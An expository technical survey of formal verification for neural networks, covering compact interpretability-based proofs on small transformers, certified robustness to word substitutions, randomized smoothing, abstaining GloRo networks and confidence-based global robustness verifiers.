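In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models. Each of these has about 8,300 weights and a single attention layer, which sets how much each position of the input contributes to the output.

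The task defines the correct answer for every input, so running a network on all 16.8 million sequences gives its exact accuracy and identifies every error. The networks average 99.92% accuracy, or about 13,400 errors each.

Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. They wanted a program that takes the weights of any such network and returns a lower bound on its true accuracy. The length of the proof is the amount of computation the program performs. A program that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy. Always returning 0% is also valid and takes almost no computation, but the bound is useless because it holds for every network.

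To find something in between, they used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a network's weights implement. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, wherever the two appear. If the input contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 still gets 53% of the attention.

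### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The first shortcut uses the way attention combines positions. Consider the input (12, 30, 50, 41) and some wrong answer w. Leaving aside the small effect of order, w beats 50 only if the sum

h(12) + h(30) + h(50) + h(41)

is positive, where h depends on w and on the last number, 41. Since h(12) + h(30) is the average of 2h(12) and 2h(30), the sum lies halfway between the sums for (12, 12, 50, 41) and (30, 30, 50, 41). If w loses on both of those inputs, it also loses on the original.

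The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such triples, which is why Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic. To account for the order of the numbers, the program assumes the least favourable order. It counts a sequence as correct only if the network passes the check on every simpler sequence related to it, so a single failure can rule out many sequences that the network gets right.

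Even shorter proofs use pairs of numbers, of which there are 4,096. They take the worst case of each part of the network separately and add the results. This bound can be very loose because one quantity may affect two parts in opposite directions, which is also why interval bounds were loose on Bollig's maximum network.

Suppose y and z are each 0 or 1, and the two parts are −10y and 10y + z. Their sum is z, which is never below 0, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues tighten such bounds by moving the average of the second part over z, which is 10y + 0.5, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.5 and the remainder is at least −0.5, so the bound rises to 0. This "mean+diff" trick doubles the accuracy they can prove with about the same amount of computation.

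| Proof | Accuracy proved (mean) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

By these estimates, the cubic proof reduces computation by a factor of about four million. But the estimate for running every sequence looks too high. It implies 8.4 million operations per sequence, whereas passing four positions through 8,300 weights takes about 70,000. Using the lower figure, the reduction is closer to a factor of 35,000.

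### Why look for a proof when enumeration works

Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could run every input and compare. A shorter proof is therefore unnecessary at this length, but they wanted to know whether formal reasoning about a network can ever take less computation than brute force.

The same proof strategies work on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the cubic proof guarantees average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Gross and colleagues estimate that running a network on every sequence of 20 numbers would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

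Random sampling is a strong alternative to proof for someone who only wants to know the average accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million random sequences give the accuracy to within 0.14 percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the sequence length. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the true accuracy for 20 numbers and got 99.5%, far above the 88.4% they could prove. But a proof doesn't have the 5% chance of error that sampling does, and its checks show which sequences it covers, which matters if an adversary chooses the input.

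The proofs also test explanations. The program must assume the worst case for anything an explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a low bound or a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) argues that the method is useful because it measures both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs this way on networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, which give 14,400 input pairs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of this network's symmetry, a single run gives the margin by which the right answer wins on every pair. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and counts a pair as correct if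 the margin is larger than that difference. The count is a valid lower bound on the number of pairs the real network gets right even if the explanation is false, though a false explanation can make the bound lower.

This took 0.75 seconds per network, versus 2.2 seconds for running every pair. Of 100 networks, 45 received a bound of at least 95%. Roughly half received 0%, even though running every pair showed an average accuracy of 100%. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with low bounds did not work as they had thought, so the low bounds came from a gap in the explanation rather than a fault in the network. An earlier explanation of the same networks gave no useful bound for any of them.

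Listing every input would not have revealed this gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes an earlier study of networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, because it described part of a network by enumerating its inputs. Enumeration reproduces the function without explaining or compressing it, and is not feasible for larger inputs.

### Larger networks and accumulating errors

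Each of these proofs required researchers to study a particular kind of network and write the argument by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a general procedure instead. A crosscoder is a second model, trained to describe the activity in all of a network's layers using one shared set of features. The procedure replaces the activity in each layer with the crosscoder's description and tracks the error from layer to layer:

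εₗ = Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + δₗ.

Here εₗ bounds the total error at layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference, and δₗ is the new error the layer introduces. If every layer has K = 3 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.13 after three layers and 295 after ten.

The experiments used small language models such as TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which writes simple stories. The bounds were informative for a single layer of a certain type but vacuous for a whole model. The proof was only meant to bound the model's loss on its training data, a finite list, so running the model on every item would give the exact answer.

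Gross and colleagues had met the same obstacle in a one-layer network. When they approximated four weight matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound became trivial, although the actual error was small. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. If so, better interpretability tools alone won't make these proofs work for large models. Some of their suggestions for future work replace the worst case with a typical one, which would give up the guarantee.

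### Word substitutions: too many sentences to run

For ordinary text, a more modest goal is to certify one text at a time. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace any number of words, each from a fixed list of similar words. (This is not the Jia of the aircraft grid work.) Each list contains up to eight alternatives, and a language model removes those that don't fit the sentence.

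If each of 20 words in a sentence has six choices, including the original, there are 6²⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible sentences. At a million sentences per second, running the network on all of them would take 116 years. The median film review in IMDB, a standard dataset for sentiment analysis, has 10³¹ variants.

A classifier could avoid the problem by treating similar words as the same word. Jia and colleagues considered this, but chains of similar words put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". These are the linked groups from the exact condition for global robustness, so a classifier that ignored every replacement would have to treat all those words alike. Jia and colleagues therefore certify each review separately and allow each word to be replaced only once, from its own list.

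Their method, interval bound propagation, has three steps:

1. Represent each allowed word as a list of numbers, called its word vector. For each position in the text, record the smallest and largest value of every number in the vectors. This gives a box that contains all the allowed words.
2. Propagate these ranges through the network layer by layer. To multiply two ranges, for example, compute the products of their endpoints and keep the smallest and largest.
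3. Compare the lowest possible score for the right class with the highest possible score for the other. If the first is higher, the classifier is right on every combination of words.

The amount of computation grows with the total length of the word lists, not the number of combinations. But each box also contains vectors that belong to no word. Suppose a position allows three words with the vectors (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), and the classifier adds up all the numbers in a sentence. Each of these words adds exactly 4 to the total, but the box allows anything from 2 to 6. With 20 such positions, the total is always 80, while the bounds are 40 and 120.

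In this example, the words contribute to the score independently, so a program can choose the worst word at each position separately. For 20 words with six choices each, this takes 120 checks instead of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ runs, and no boxes are needed. Bounding becomes necessary once later layers combine the words in non-linear ways. Jia and colleagues use this independence at the start of the network, where they pass each candidate word through an extra layer, trained to make the boxes fit tightly, before drawing the box. Without this layer, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the reviews they used for development.

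### Certified and attacked accuracy in 2019

Jia and colleagues trained networks to classify the training reviews correctly and keep the worst-case bound low. For comparison, they trained others normally or with randomly altered copies of each review. They then attacked 1,000 test reviews with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its most promising attempts. The table shows the results for convolutional networks.

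| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To keep the interval bound low | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true share of robust reviews lies between the two figures in each row. Enumeration would give the exact share but would take too long. For the third network, only eight of the 1,000 reviews remain unsettled, so the bounds are close to the exact share. For the second, 349 remain unsettled, and the bounds are too far apart to show much about how robust it is.

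Interval bounds are therefore informative mainly for networks trained to suit them, and that training has drawbacks. The third network classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 89% for the ordinary one. It also fitted its training reviews poorly, and making it larger did not help. But computing all 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

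The remaining failures were mostly on reviews where the network's confidence was already low. Before the attack, its confidence in the right class exceeded 70% for only 14% of the reviews that the attack turned into errors, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

A developer also learns less from a failed certificate than from an enumeration that finds an error. Enumeration identifies the misclassified sentence, whereas interval bounds give only two overlapping ranges, and the combination of values that makes them overlap may not correspond to any sentence.

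Both methods depend on the lists of replacements. If a listed replacement changes the meaning of a review, the classifier can be certified only if it mislabels the changed review. The certificate does not cover inserted or deleted words, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work.

### A limit on the number of edits

Limiting how many words may change can make enumeration practical again. For 20 words with five alternatives each, the numbers of possible sentences are as follows.

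| Words changed, at most | Sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 4,851 |
| 3 | 147,351 |
| 4 | 3.2 million |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

At 100 sentences per second, a program could check every change of up to three words in 25 minutes and every change of up to four words in about nine hours.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, define accuracy both by exhaustive search and by interval bounds. Their example is the sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", with up to three typing errors. They count 2,951 variants, which a small network could process almost instantly. This is the sum of 26, 325 and 2,600, the numbers of ways to choose one, two or three of the sentence's 26 letters, so the total is correct only if each letter has one possible replacement. If each letter could be replaced by any of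 five neighbouring keys, there would be 333,255 variants.

A box is a poor description of a limited number of edits, because it includes the sentences in which every symbol has changed. Huang and colleagues use a smaller region. Let x be the original sentence in vector form, and let a and b be the changes made by two separate edits. Then

x + a + b = ½(x + 2a) + ½(x + 2b).

The sentence with both edits lies halfway between two points, each of which makes only one of the edits, at twice its size. So the region spanned by x and all the doubled single edits contains every sentence with up to two edits. For the 20-word sentence, the program passes this region's 101 corners through the network's first layer, instead of 4,851 sentences, and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers.

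### Certificates for language models

Interval bounds did not work on deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval bounds on BERT, a transformer for text, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 76.45% on IMDB.

Randomized smoothing avoids the layers altogether, and a version for text replaces words at random instead of adding noise to pixels. Suppose that changing one input word changes the probability of any set of altered copies by at most d. If the winning class has probability p, it keeps a majority after r changed words whenever

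p − rd > ½.

With p = 0.997 and d = 0.1, the certificate covers four changed words. For d to be small, similar words must share most of their random replacements, which brings back the problem of chains. According to the 2022 paper, an earlier smoothing method called SAFER connects many unrelated words this way, and it gains some robustness while its accuracy on unaltered text drops from 96% to 82%.

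*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5. It measures how many word changes each certificate covers on film reviews, news articles and school mathematics problems. Each input requires 1,000 altered copies, so 2,000 test examples require two million altered texts. Even if the model gives the same answer on all 1,000 copies, the rule of three gives a lower bound on p of only about 0.997, with 95% confidence. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, so it does not protect a user who sends the model a single prompt.

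Some recent results labelled "certified" are not certificates. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on questions from Yahoo! Answers, but its results table gives accuracy under attack, measured only on questions that the network classified correctly beforehand. The network classified 63.3% of the unaltered questions correctly, so it classified about 57% of all questions correctly under attack. The same calculation gives 49% for the strongest competing method, which reduces the reported gain from 23.4 percentage points to about eight.

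Their mathematical bound also includes an unnecessary term. It limits the change in a network's output by adding two terms, one based on the steepest slope anywhere in the input region and one based on how fast the slope can change. The first term is enough by itself, just as a car that never exceeds 100 kilometres per hour covers at most 100 kilometres in an hour, however hard it accelerates. Adding the second term can only loosen the bound, although training a network to have small values of both may still make it harder to attack.

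For transformers, a more promising approach is to track how the attention weights depend on each other. The weights always add up to 1, but intervals treat them separately. If two positions have attention scores that each range from 0 to 1, the upper bound on each weight is 0.73, so the two bounds add up to 1.46. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe sets of inputs in a way that preserves the exact total through each transformer block. They use this to certify statements about a network's internals, such as which positions receive the most attention. The statements hold throughout a bounded region around one input, so they cover infinitely many points instead of a finite list of sentences.

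## Guarantees for the whole domain, except where the network is unsure

A test set, a grid or a description of a scene fixes the input set before the network runs. Another approach covers the whole input domain except the inputs on which the network is unsure. The exception is necessary because every useful classifier changes its answer somewhere, and no guarantee can hold right next to such a change. If the network is unsure at those places, a guarantee can still hold for all other inputs. This approach needs no description of realistic inputs, because the network's own scores determine which inputs the guarantee covers.

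### Networks that can abstain

Leino and colleagues build the exemption into the network. Their GloRo networks (short for "globally robust") have one extra class, which means "abstain". Suppose class j has the highest score on an input x. Let yᵢ be the score of class i, and let Kᵢ be its Lipschitz bound. The score for abstaining is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + K_j)ε over all classes i other than j.

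The network predicts j if y_j is above y⊥ and abstains otherwise. For example, take three classes with K_A = 1, K_B = 1 and K_C = 3, and ε = 0.5. When A has the highest score, the formula adds 1 to B's score and 2 to C's.

| Scores for A, B and C | B plus 1 | C plus 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 3.5, 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | A |
| 4.2, 3.5, 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | Abstain |
| 5.0, 1.0, 3.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | Abstain |

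A leads by 1.5 in both the first and third rows. The network abstains in the third because C's score can rise three times as fast as B's.

Whenever the network predicts class j instead of abstaining, the score of class j exceeds that of every other class i by more than (Kᵢ + K_j)ε. No input change of size at most ε can close that gap, so the underlying classifier is locally robust at radius ε.

The guarantee for pairs of inputs reaches twice as far:

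for all x and x′: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 2ε, the network gives both the same class or abstains on at least one of them.

This follows from the midpoint argument, which shows that two locally robust points with different classes are more than 2ε apart. Equivalently, as Leino and colleagues note, a network only needs to use ε/2 in its abstaining score to be globally robust at radius ε.

The one-feature classifier shows both radii. With its threshold at 0.55, let the two scores be x − 0.55 and 0.55 − x, so that each has a Lipschitz bound of 1. For ε = 0.1, the network abstains on inputs from 0.45 to 0.65. It answers on all five training points, and any two inputs with different answers are more than 0.2 apart. With the threshold at 0.6946, it abstains on inputs from 0.5946 to 0.7946, which include the training point 0.7. Without abstention, both classifiers get all five points right, but the second one's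 threshold is only 0.0054 from that training point.

An attacker can still make a GloRo network abstain. In the first row of the table, A leads B by 1.5, and the network answers only if the lead is more than 1. A change of 0.5 in the input could reduce the lead to 0.5, and the network would then abstain rather than give a wrong class. Ruling this out requires a lead of more than 2(Kᵢ + K_j)ε. That stricter test may be worth using where an abstention stops a vehicle or sends a case to an overworked reviewer.

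### Training for a small Lipschitz bound

An ordinary network would abstain almost everywhere. Leino and colleagues computed a Lipschitz bound on the order of ten million for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and it certified none of the test images. A GloRo network learns from the same labelled images, but "abstain" is never the right label, so training penalises abstentions as well as errors. This lowered the bound to 15.8 on CIFAR-10. The true constant was at least 11.0, so the bound was at most 1.44 times the true value.

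Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, a single bound for the whole domain can do as well as separate local ones on any finite set of points, even though a network can be steep in one place and flat in another. For two classes, consider the rule that gives each input the class of the nearest point in the set. Let the score be the distance to that rule's boundary, counted as negative on one side. This score never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance between inputs. If a local method can certify every point in the set at radius ε, points with different classes are more than 2ε apart. Each point therefore lies more than ε from the boundary, so the global bound certifies it too. The proof does not show that training will find such a function.

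The practical advantage is speed. Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds with a GloRo network, 5.8 seconds with a method that computes local bounds, and about ten hours with randomized smoothing.

### Confidence in one input or in both

GloRo networks need special training. Other researchers take a finished network and try to prove that it is robust wherever its confidence exceeds a threshold. The usual measure is softmax confidence, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

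conf(x) = e^(y_j) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + …).

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, a 2024 paper, proposed this property for a threshold τ:

for all x and x′ in R: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then F(x) = F(x′).

Confidence-based global robustness requires every confident input to be locally robust. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call this the asymmetric version and add a weaker, symmetric one, which applies only when the network is also confident about the changed input, conf(x′) > τ. Suppose a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% confident that the picture shows a cat. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The weaker version suits a system that passes low-confidence predictions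 to a person. If predictions below the threshold count as abstentions, the symmetric property is the same as the GloRo guarantee for pairs.

A classifier with one input x and class scores x and 0 shows the difference. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is above ln 3, about 1.1, or below −ln 3. Confident inputs with different classes are therefore more than 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds up to ε = 2.2. The asymmetric property holds only up to 1.1, because the nearest confident inputs are about that far from the decision boundary at x = 0. The factor of two again comes from the midpoint argument. If R is a box, proving the asymmetric property at radius ε/2 also proves the symmetric property at radius ε.

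### Searching for the lowest safe threshold

To check either version, a verifier analyses two copies of the network, one running on x and the other on x′. Bounding the copies separately gives loose bounds on the difference between them. Suppose x and x′ both lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. ReLU(x) and ReLU(x′) each lie between 0 and 1, so the separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1. But a ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so the true limit is 0.1. This looseness accumulates over several layers, so most recent methods track the difference between the copies directly.

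*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, studies how confident a network must be before a given kind of change can no longer alter its answer. It measures confidence by the lead, which is the top score minus the next highest. The verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the input with the largest lead whose answer a permitted change can still flip. The permitted changes can be small changes to every pixel, a shift in brightness or a black square over part of the image.

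Every flipped input that VHAGaR finds gives a lower bound on the safe threshold, and a mixed-integer solver gives an upper bound. A user can stop the search at any time and keep both bounds. Two additions make VHAGaR 78.6 times as fast as the solver alone. An attack that searches over both images and changes to them finds good lower bounds early, and a preliminary analysis identifies how neurons in the two copies of the network depend on each other.

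In one test, VHAGaR had to find the lead above which blackening a 3-by-3 square at the centre of an image would never switch an MNIST network's classification from 2 to 3. It found the exact threshold within three hours, while Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, still had a gap of 86.6 between its bounds. Over all the networks tested, the average gap was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

These numbers depend on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies every lead by ten without changing any prediction. For reference, a softmax confidence above τ implies a lead of more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. A gap of 1.9 is somewhat smaller than the difference between those two leads.

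### Tracking pairs with zonotopes

The 2024 method for softmax confidence ran Marabou on two copies of a network, and the largest network in its published tests had 15 ReLUs. In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs using a verifier called TwoSafe. It uses zonotopes, which describe a set of points by a centre and several directions, each with a multiplier between −1 and 1. Quantities that share a multiplier stay linked as they pass through the network, a connection that is lost when each quantity has a separate interval.

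For an input between 0 and 1 and a distance of at most 0.1, TwoSafe writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b,
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b′.

The multiplier a moves both inputs together, and b and b′ move them apart. The inputs differ by 0.05(b − b′), which never exceeds 0.1, and every permitted pair has this form. TwoSafe passes both inputs and their difference through the network layer by layer, adding a new multiplier wherever it has to approximate a ReLU.

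At the output, a linear program checks whether the copies could confidently choose different classes. If it cannot rule this out, TwoSafe halves the range of one multiplier and analyses both halves. Halving the input range instead would be unsound, because pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the cut would go unchecked.

The table shows some of the results. Each time is for a completed proof, and the limit was two hours.

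| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Particle type | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 1.9 h | 1.8 h |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 3.0 min | 2.4 min |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
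| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | 11 s |

Higher confidence thresholds usually save time because fewer pairs of inputs meet them. They can also change whether a property holds. For the activity network at ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property at 90% confidence but found a counterexample at 60%. The network assigns different activities to two inputs that differ by at most 0.01 in each feature, each with more than 60% confidence.

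The activity result is the most impressive because it covers the network's entire normalised input range, from −1 to 1 in all 561 features. A change of 0.01 is half a percent of that range. However, the network's training included a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier.

The aircraft proof is described as "global" but applies to only about 0.02% of the operating range, because it uses the input ranges of φ₁, the property about a distant, slow intruder. It may not cover any input at all. Athavale and colleagues warn that the guarantee is empty if no input reaches the required confidence. As a quick check, they looked for confident inputs at the centres of the regions they analysed, and they found some for every network except this one. The aircraft networks estimate costs, so their training doesn't push softmax confidence towards 1. The result also concerns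 advisories only if the researchers reversed the scores first, because the networks choose the advisory with the lowest cost, while the paper's definition picks the highest score.

It is easy to produce a guarantee that covers no inputs. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but, unless the scores were very large, makes the softmax confidences nearly equal across classes. The network then passes at a threshold of 60% because no pair of inputs meets the confidence condition. Any such proof should come with the share of real inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold.

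### Limits on how much the output changes

Some verifiers leave out confidence and classes altogether. They prove that no score changes by more than a fixed amount β:

for all x and x′ in R: if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ β.

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, by Wang, Huang and Zhu, certifies robustness over the whole input domain by comparing two copies of the network. It adds variables for the difference between the copies at every neuron. In a small example with two inputs, two approximation techniques overestimated the range of the output difference by factors of 7.5 and 10.9 when they treated the copies separately. With the added variables, the factors fell to 1.5 and 1.38. The method handled networks with more than 5,000 neurons in five hours, while exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a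 day.

This property is useful when the output is a physical quantity. If a network estimates the distance to the car in front and β is half a metre, a small disturbance can change the estimate by at most half a metre. The property is much less informative for a classifier. If no score can change by more than 0.1, an input with scores of 5.01 and 5.00 can still change class, but one with scores of 8 and 5 cannot. In general, a class that leads by more than 2β cannot lose its lead, so the bound does give a confidence threshold. But β alone doesn't show how many inputs have such a lead, and dividing the scores by 1,000 would make β a thousand times smaller without making the classifier more robust.

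*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presented SABRE, a verifier for the same property. When its bounds are too loose, SABRE picks a neuron and considers two cases separately, one where the neuron's input is larger in the first copy and one where it is larger in the second. This helps because a ReLU never reverses the sign of a difference. If the difference is positive before the ReLU, it lies between zero and its old value afterwards. If the sign is unknown, a linear bound has to cover both cases and the space between them.

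Ordinary branch and bound splits on whether a ReLU is on or off in one copy. The table's fourth column shows how many problems an existing method, RaVeN, settled without splitting. The last two columns show how many more each kind of splitting settled, using the better of two variants for on-off splitting.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | No splitting | Added by SABRE | Added by on-off splitting |
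|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

The time limits ranged from seven minutes for the aircraft networks to two hours for the hardest photographs. SABRE settled 319 of 817 problems, or 39%, counting those that needed no splitting. On-off splitting did better on CIFAR-10, mainly at the smallest distance between inputs. SABRE is also incomplete, because knowing the sign of every difference doesn't determine which ReLUs are on.

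The neuron counts are much larger than TwoSafe's, but the input sets are much smaller. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, Fukuda and colleagues chose a seed image and compared only pairs of images within an L∞ ball around it. The largest ball had a radius of 12/256, or about 0.05. The results cover pairs of inputs, as global robustness requires, but only near the seed image.

### How much of a test set is exempt

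For GloRo networks, the published accuracies bound the share of test images on which the network abstains. The network abstains on every image that the underlying classifier gets right but that isn't counted as certified, and it may or may not abstain on misclassified images. The first percentage in the table is the accuracy without abstaining.

| Dataset | L2 radius | Correct | Correct and certified | No answer |
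|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% | 34.2% to 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 18.6% to 41.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 13.1% to 77.6% |

At a radius of 0.3, the network gives no answer for about 4% of MNIST images, which is tolerable, but at 1.58 the share is about nine times as large. On CIFAR-10, at least 18.6% of images get no answer at a radius that allows a single colour value to change by only 36 of 255 levels. The guarantee holds for the whole domain in every row, so users can't tell from the word "global" how often they will get an answer.

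The exempt share is even easier to measure for a confidence threshold. It takes one run of the network on each test image, without a solver, and a count of the confidences at or below τ. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the margin of error for new images from the same source. Athavale and colleagues do not include this count in their evaluation, so the practical value of the activity-recognition proof is hard to judge. With a threshold of 90%, the proof might cover nearly all the sensor readings from real people or only a small fraction.

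### Confident answers to meaningless inputs

A confident answer can still be wrong. On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network's underlying classifier is wrong on 23% of the test images. If the network abstains on none of those, 28% of the answers it gives are wrong, each with a valid certificate. On TinyImageNet, the same calculation gives 74%. These are upper limits, and the true error rates are probably lower because misclassified images tend to have smaller leads. But no robustness proof can show that they are lower, because the property it proves doesn't involve the correct label.

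High confidence doesn't make an input meaningful either. The one-feature classifier with its threshold at 0.55 has a lead of 0.3 at the training point 0.7. If a broken sensor reports 50, the lead is 98.9, so the classifier is far more confident about the faulty reading than about anything it was trained on. Image classifiers can likewise be confident about visual noise, and a rule that abstains when the lead is small would still classify those images.

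Noise images can also weaken the guarantee for real images. The threshold has to be high enough for every input in the domain, so a single noise image that the network classifies confidently, but that a small change can flip, raises the threshold for all photographs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VHAGaR with a search that started only from images in a dataset. The highest lead at which VHAGaR could flip an input was on average 9.2 times the highest lead found by the dataset search. The dataset search may have missed some vulnerable images, which would explain part of the difference. To the extent that the difference comes from noise, the threshold excludes many robust photographs from the guarantee.

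Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen note that their property could in theory be restricted to meaningful inputs, but this would require a formal description of those inputs, which is generally not available.

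## Whether knowing the inputs makes a learned model unnecessary

Someone who knows every possible input and the right answer to each could store the pairs and look the answers up. Izza and Marques-Silva use this to object to certificates on finite sets. They accept that such a certificate rules out adversarial examples as long as every input in use belongs to the set, but they argue that people who knew their inputs in advance would not need a learned model. They are criticizing Ruan and colleagues' work on finite test sets, and they add that region certificates such as DeepSafe's are more general but have similar limits.

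A finite list of certificates covers more than this suggests. Ruan and colleagues start from a list of images, but each certificate covers every image in a ball around a listed one. If brightness varies continuously, changing a single pixel is enough to produce infinitely many images in that ball. A user therefore doesn't need to know the inputs, only that each one will lie close to a listed image.

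### A stronger version of the objection

The objection can be extended to regions. Suppose a verifier proves that a network answers l for every input in a set X, and that l is the right answer throughout X. Then the rule

if x is in X, answer l

is right on all the same inputs without a network. DeepSafe's 18 safe regions for the collision-avoidance network are an example. A program could store each region as five coordinates, a radius and an advisory, which takes 504 bytes for all 18 at four bytes per number. The network takes 53 kB. It also answers outside the regions, but no proof covers those answers. A learned model would then be redundant wherever it has a certificate and unproven wherever someone needs it.

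This argument works only if the proof specifies the right answer in advance, and many certificates do not. When a GloRo network certifies a new photograph, the class comes from the network, and nobody has a list of answers that could replace it. The aircraft property φ₃ rules out one of the five advisories when the intruder is straight ahead, but the network must still choose among the other four.

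### Inputs, outputs, storage and search

Knowing the inputs is not enough to replace a network with a table. The table also requires the right output for each input, enough storage for the pairs, and a way to find the right pair in time.

Knowing which inputs are possible does not make a learned model unnecessary, because it does not provide the correct output for each input. Given unlimited time, a short program could print every greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, but the list would not show which images contain a 7. A constraint that excludes impossible loan applicants does not identify the ones who will repay.

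A learned model may be unnecessary even when there are too many input-output pairs to store. A table giving the largest of twenty integers between 0 and 63 would need about 10³⁶ entries, but a few lines of ordinary code give the right answer every time. A learned model is useful when nobody can write such code, or when the code takes too long to run.

A lookup table is feasible for Yang and Rinard's road scene, but searching it is slow. Each of their 960,000 boxes of images belongs to a tile of camera positions 0.1 units wide. If only one box contains a given image, a program can report the middle of its tile and be within 0.05 units of the true offset. If several boxes contain the image, the program can only report the range of their tiles. The proved error bound for the network is 12.66 units, so the table may be far more accurate than the network it was built to check. But a car at 30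 metres per second travels 31 metres during a full search, compared with 1.2 metres when the network's estimate is used as an index to narrow the search.

### A network plus its exceptions

The objection is strongest for the aircraft grid, because a table of advisories could exactly replace Jia and Rinard's rounded network. The network receives only 860,672 different inputs, and the developers know the intended output for each.

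The table is also faster to use. Four of the five inputs have evenly spaced grid values, so the program finds the nearest one by subtracting, dividing and rounding. The distances are unevenly spaced, but the gaps between them are all multiples of 5 feet, so Jia and Rinard use a small array that gives the nearest grid distance for each 5-foot step. The program then reads one table entry, while the large network performs about 61,000 multiplications per answer.

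The network's remaining advantage is that it takes less memory than the table. But a system that must give the table's advisory at every point also has to store the exceptions, the points where the network disagrees with the table. On Jia and Rinard's grid, each exception takes 20 bits for its position and 3 bits for the right advisory.

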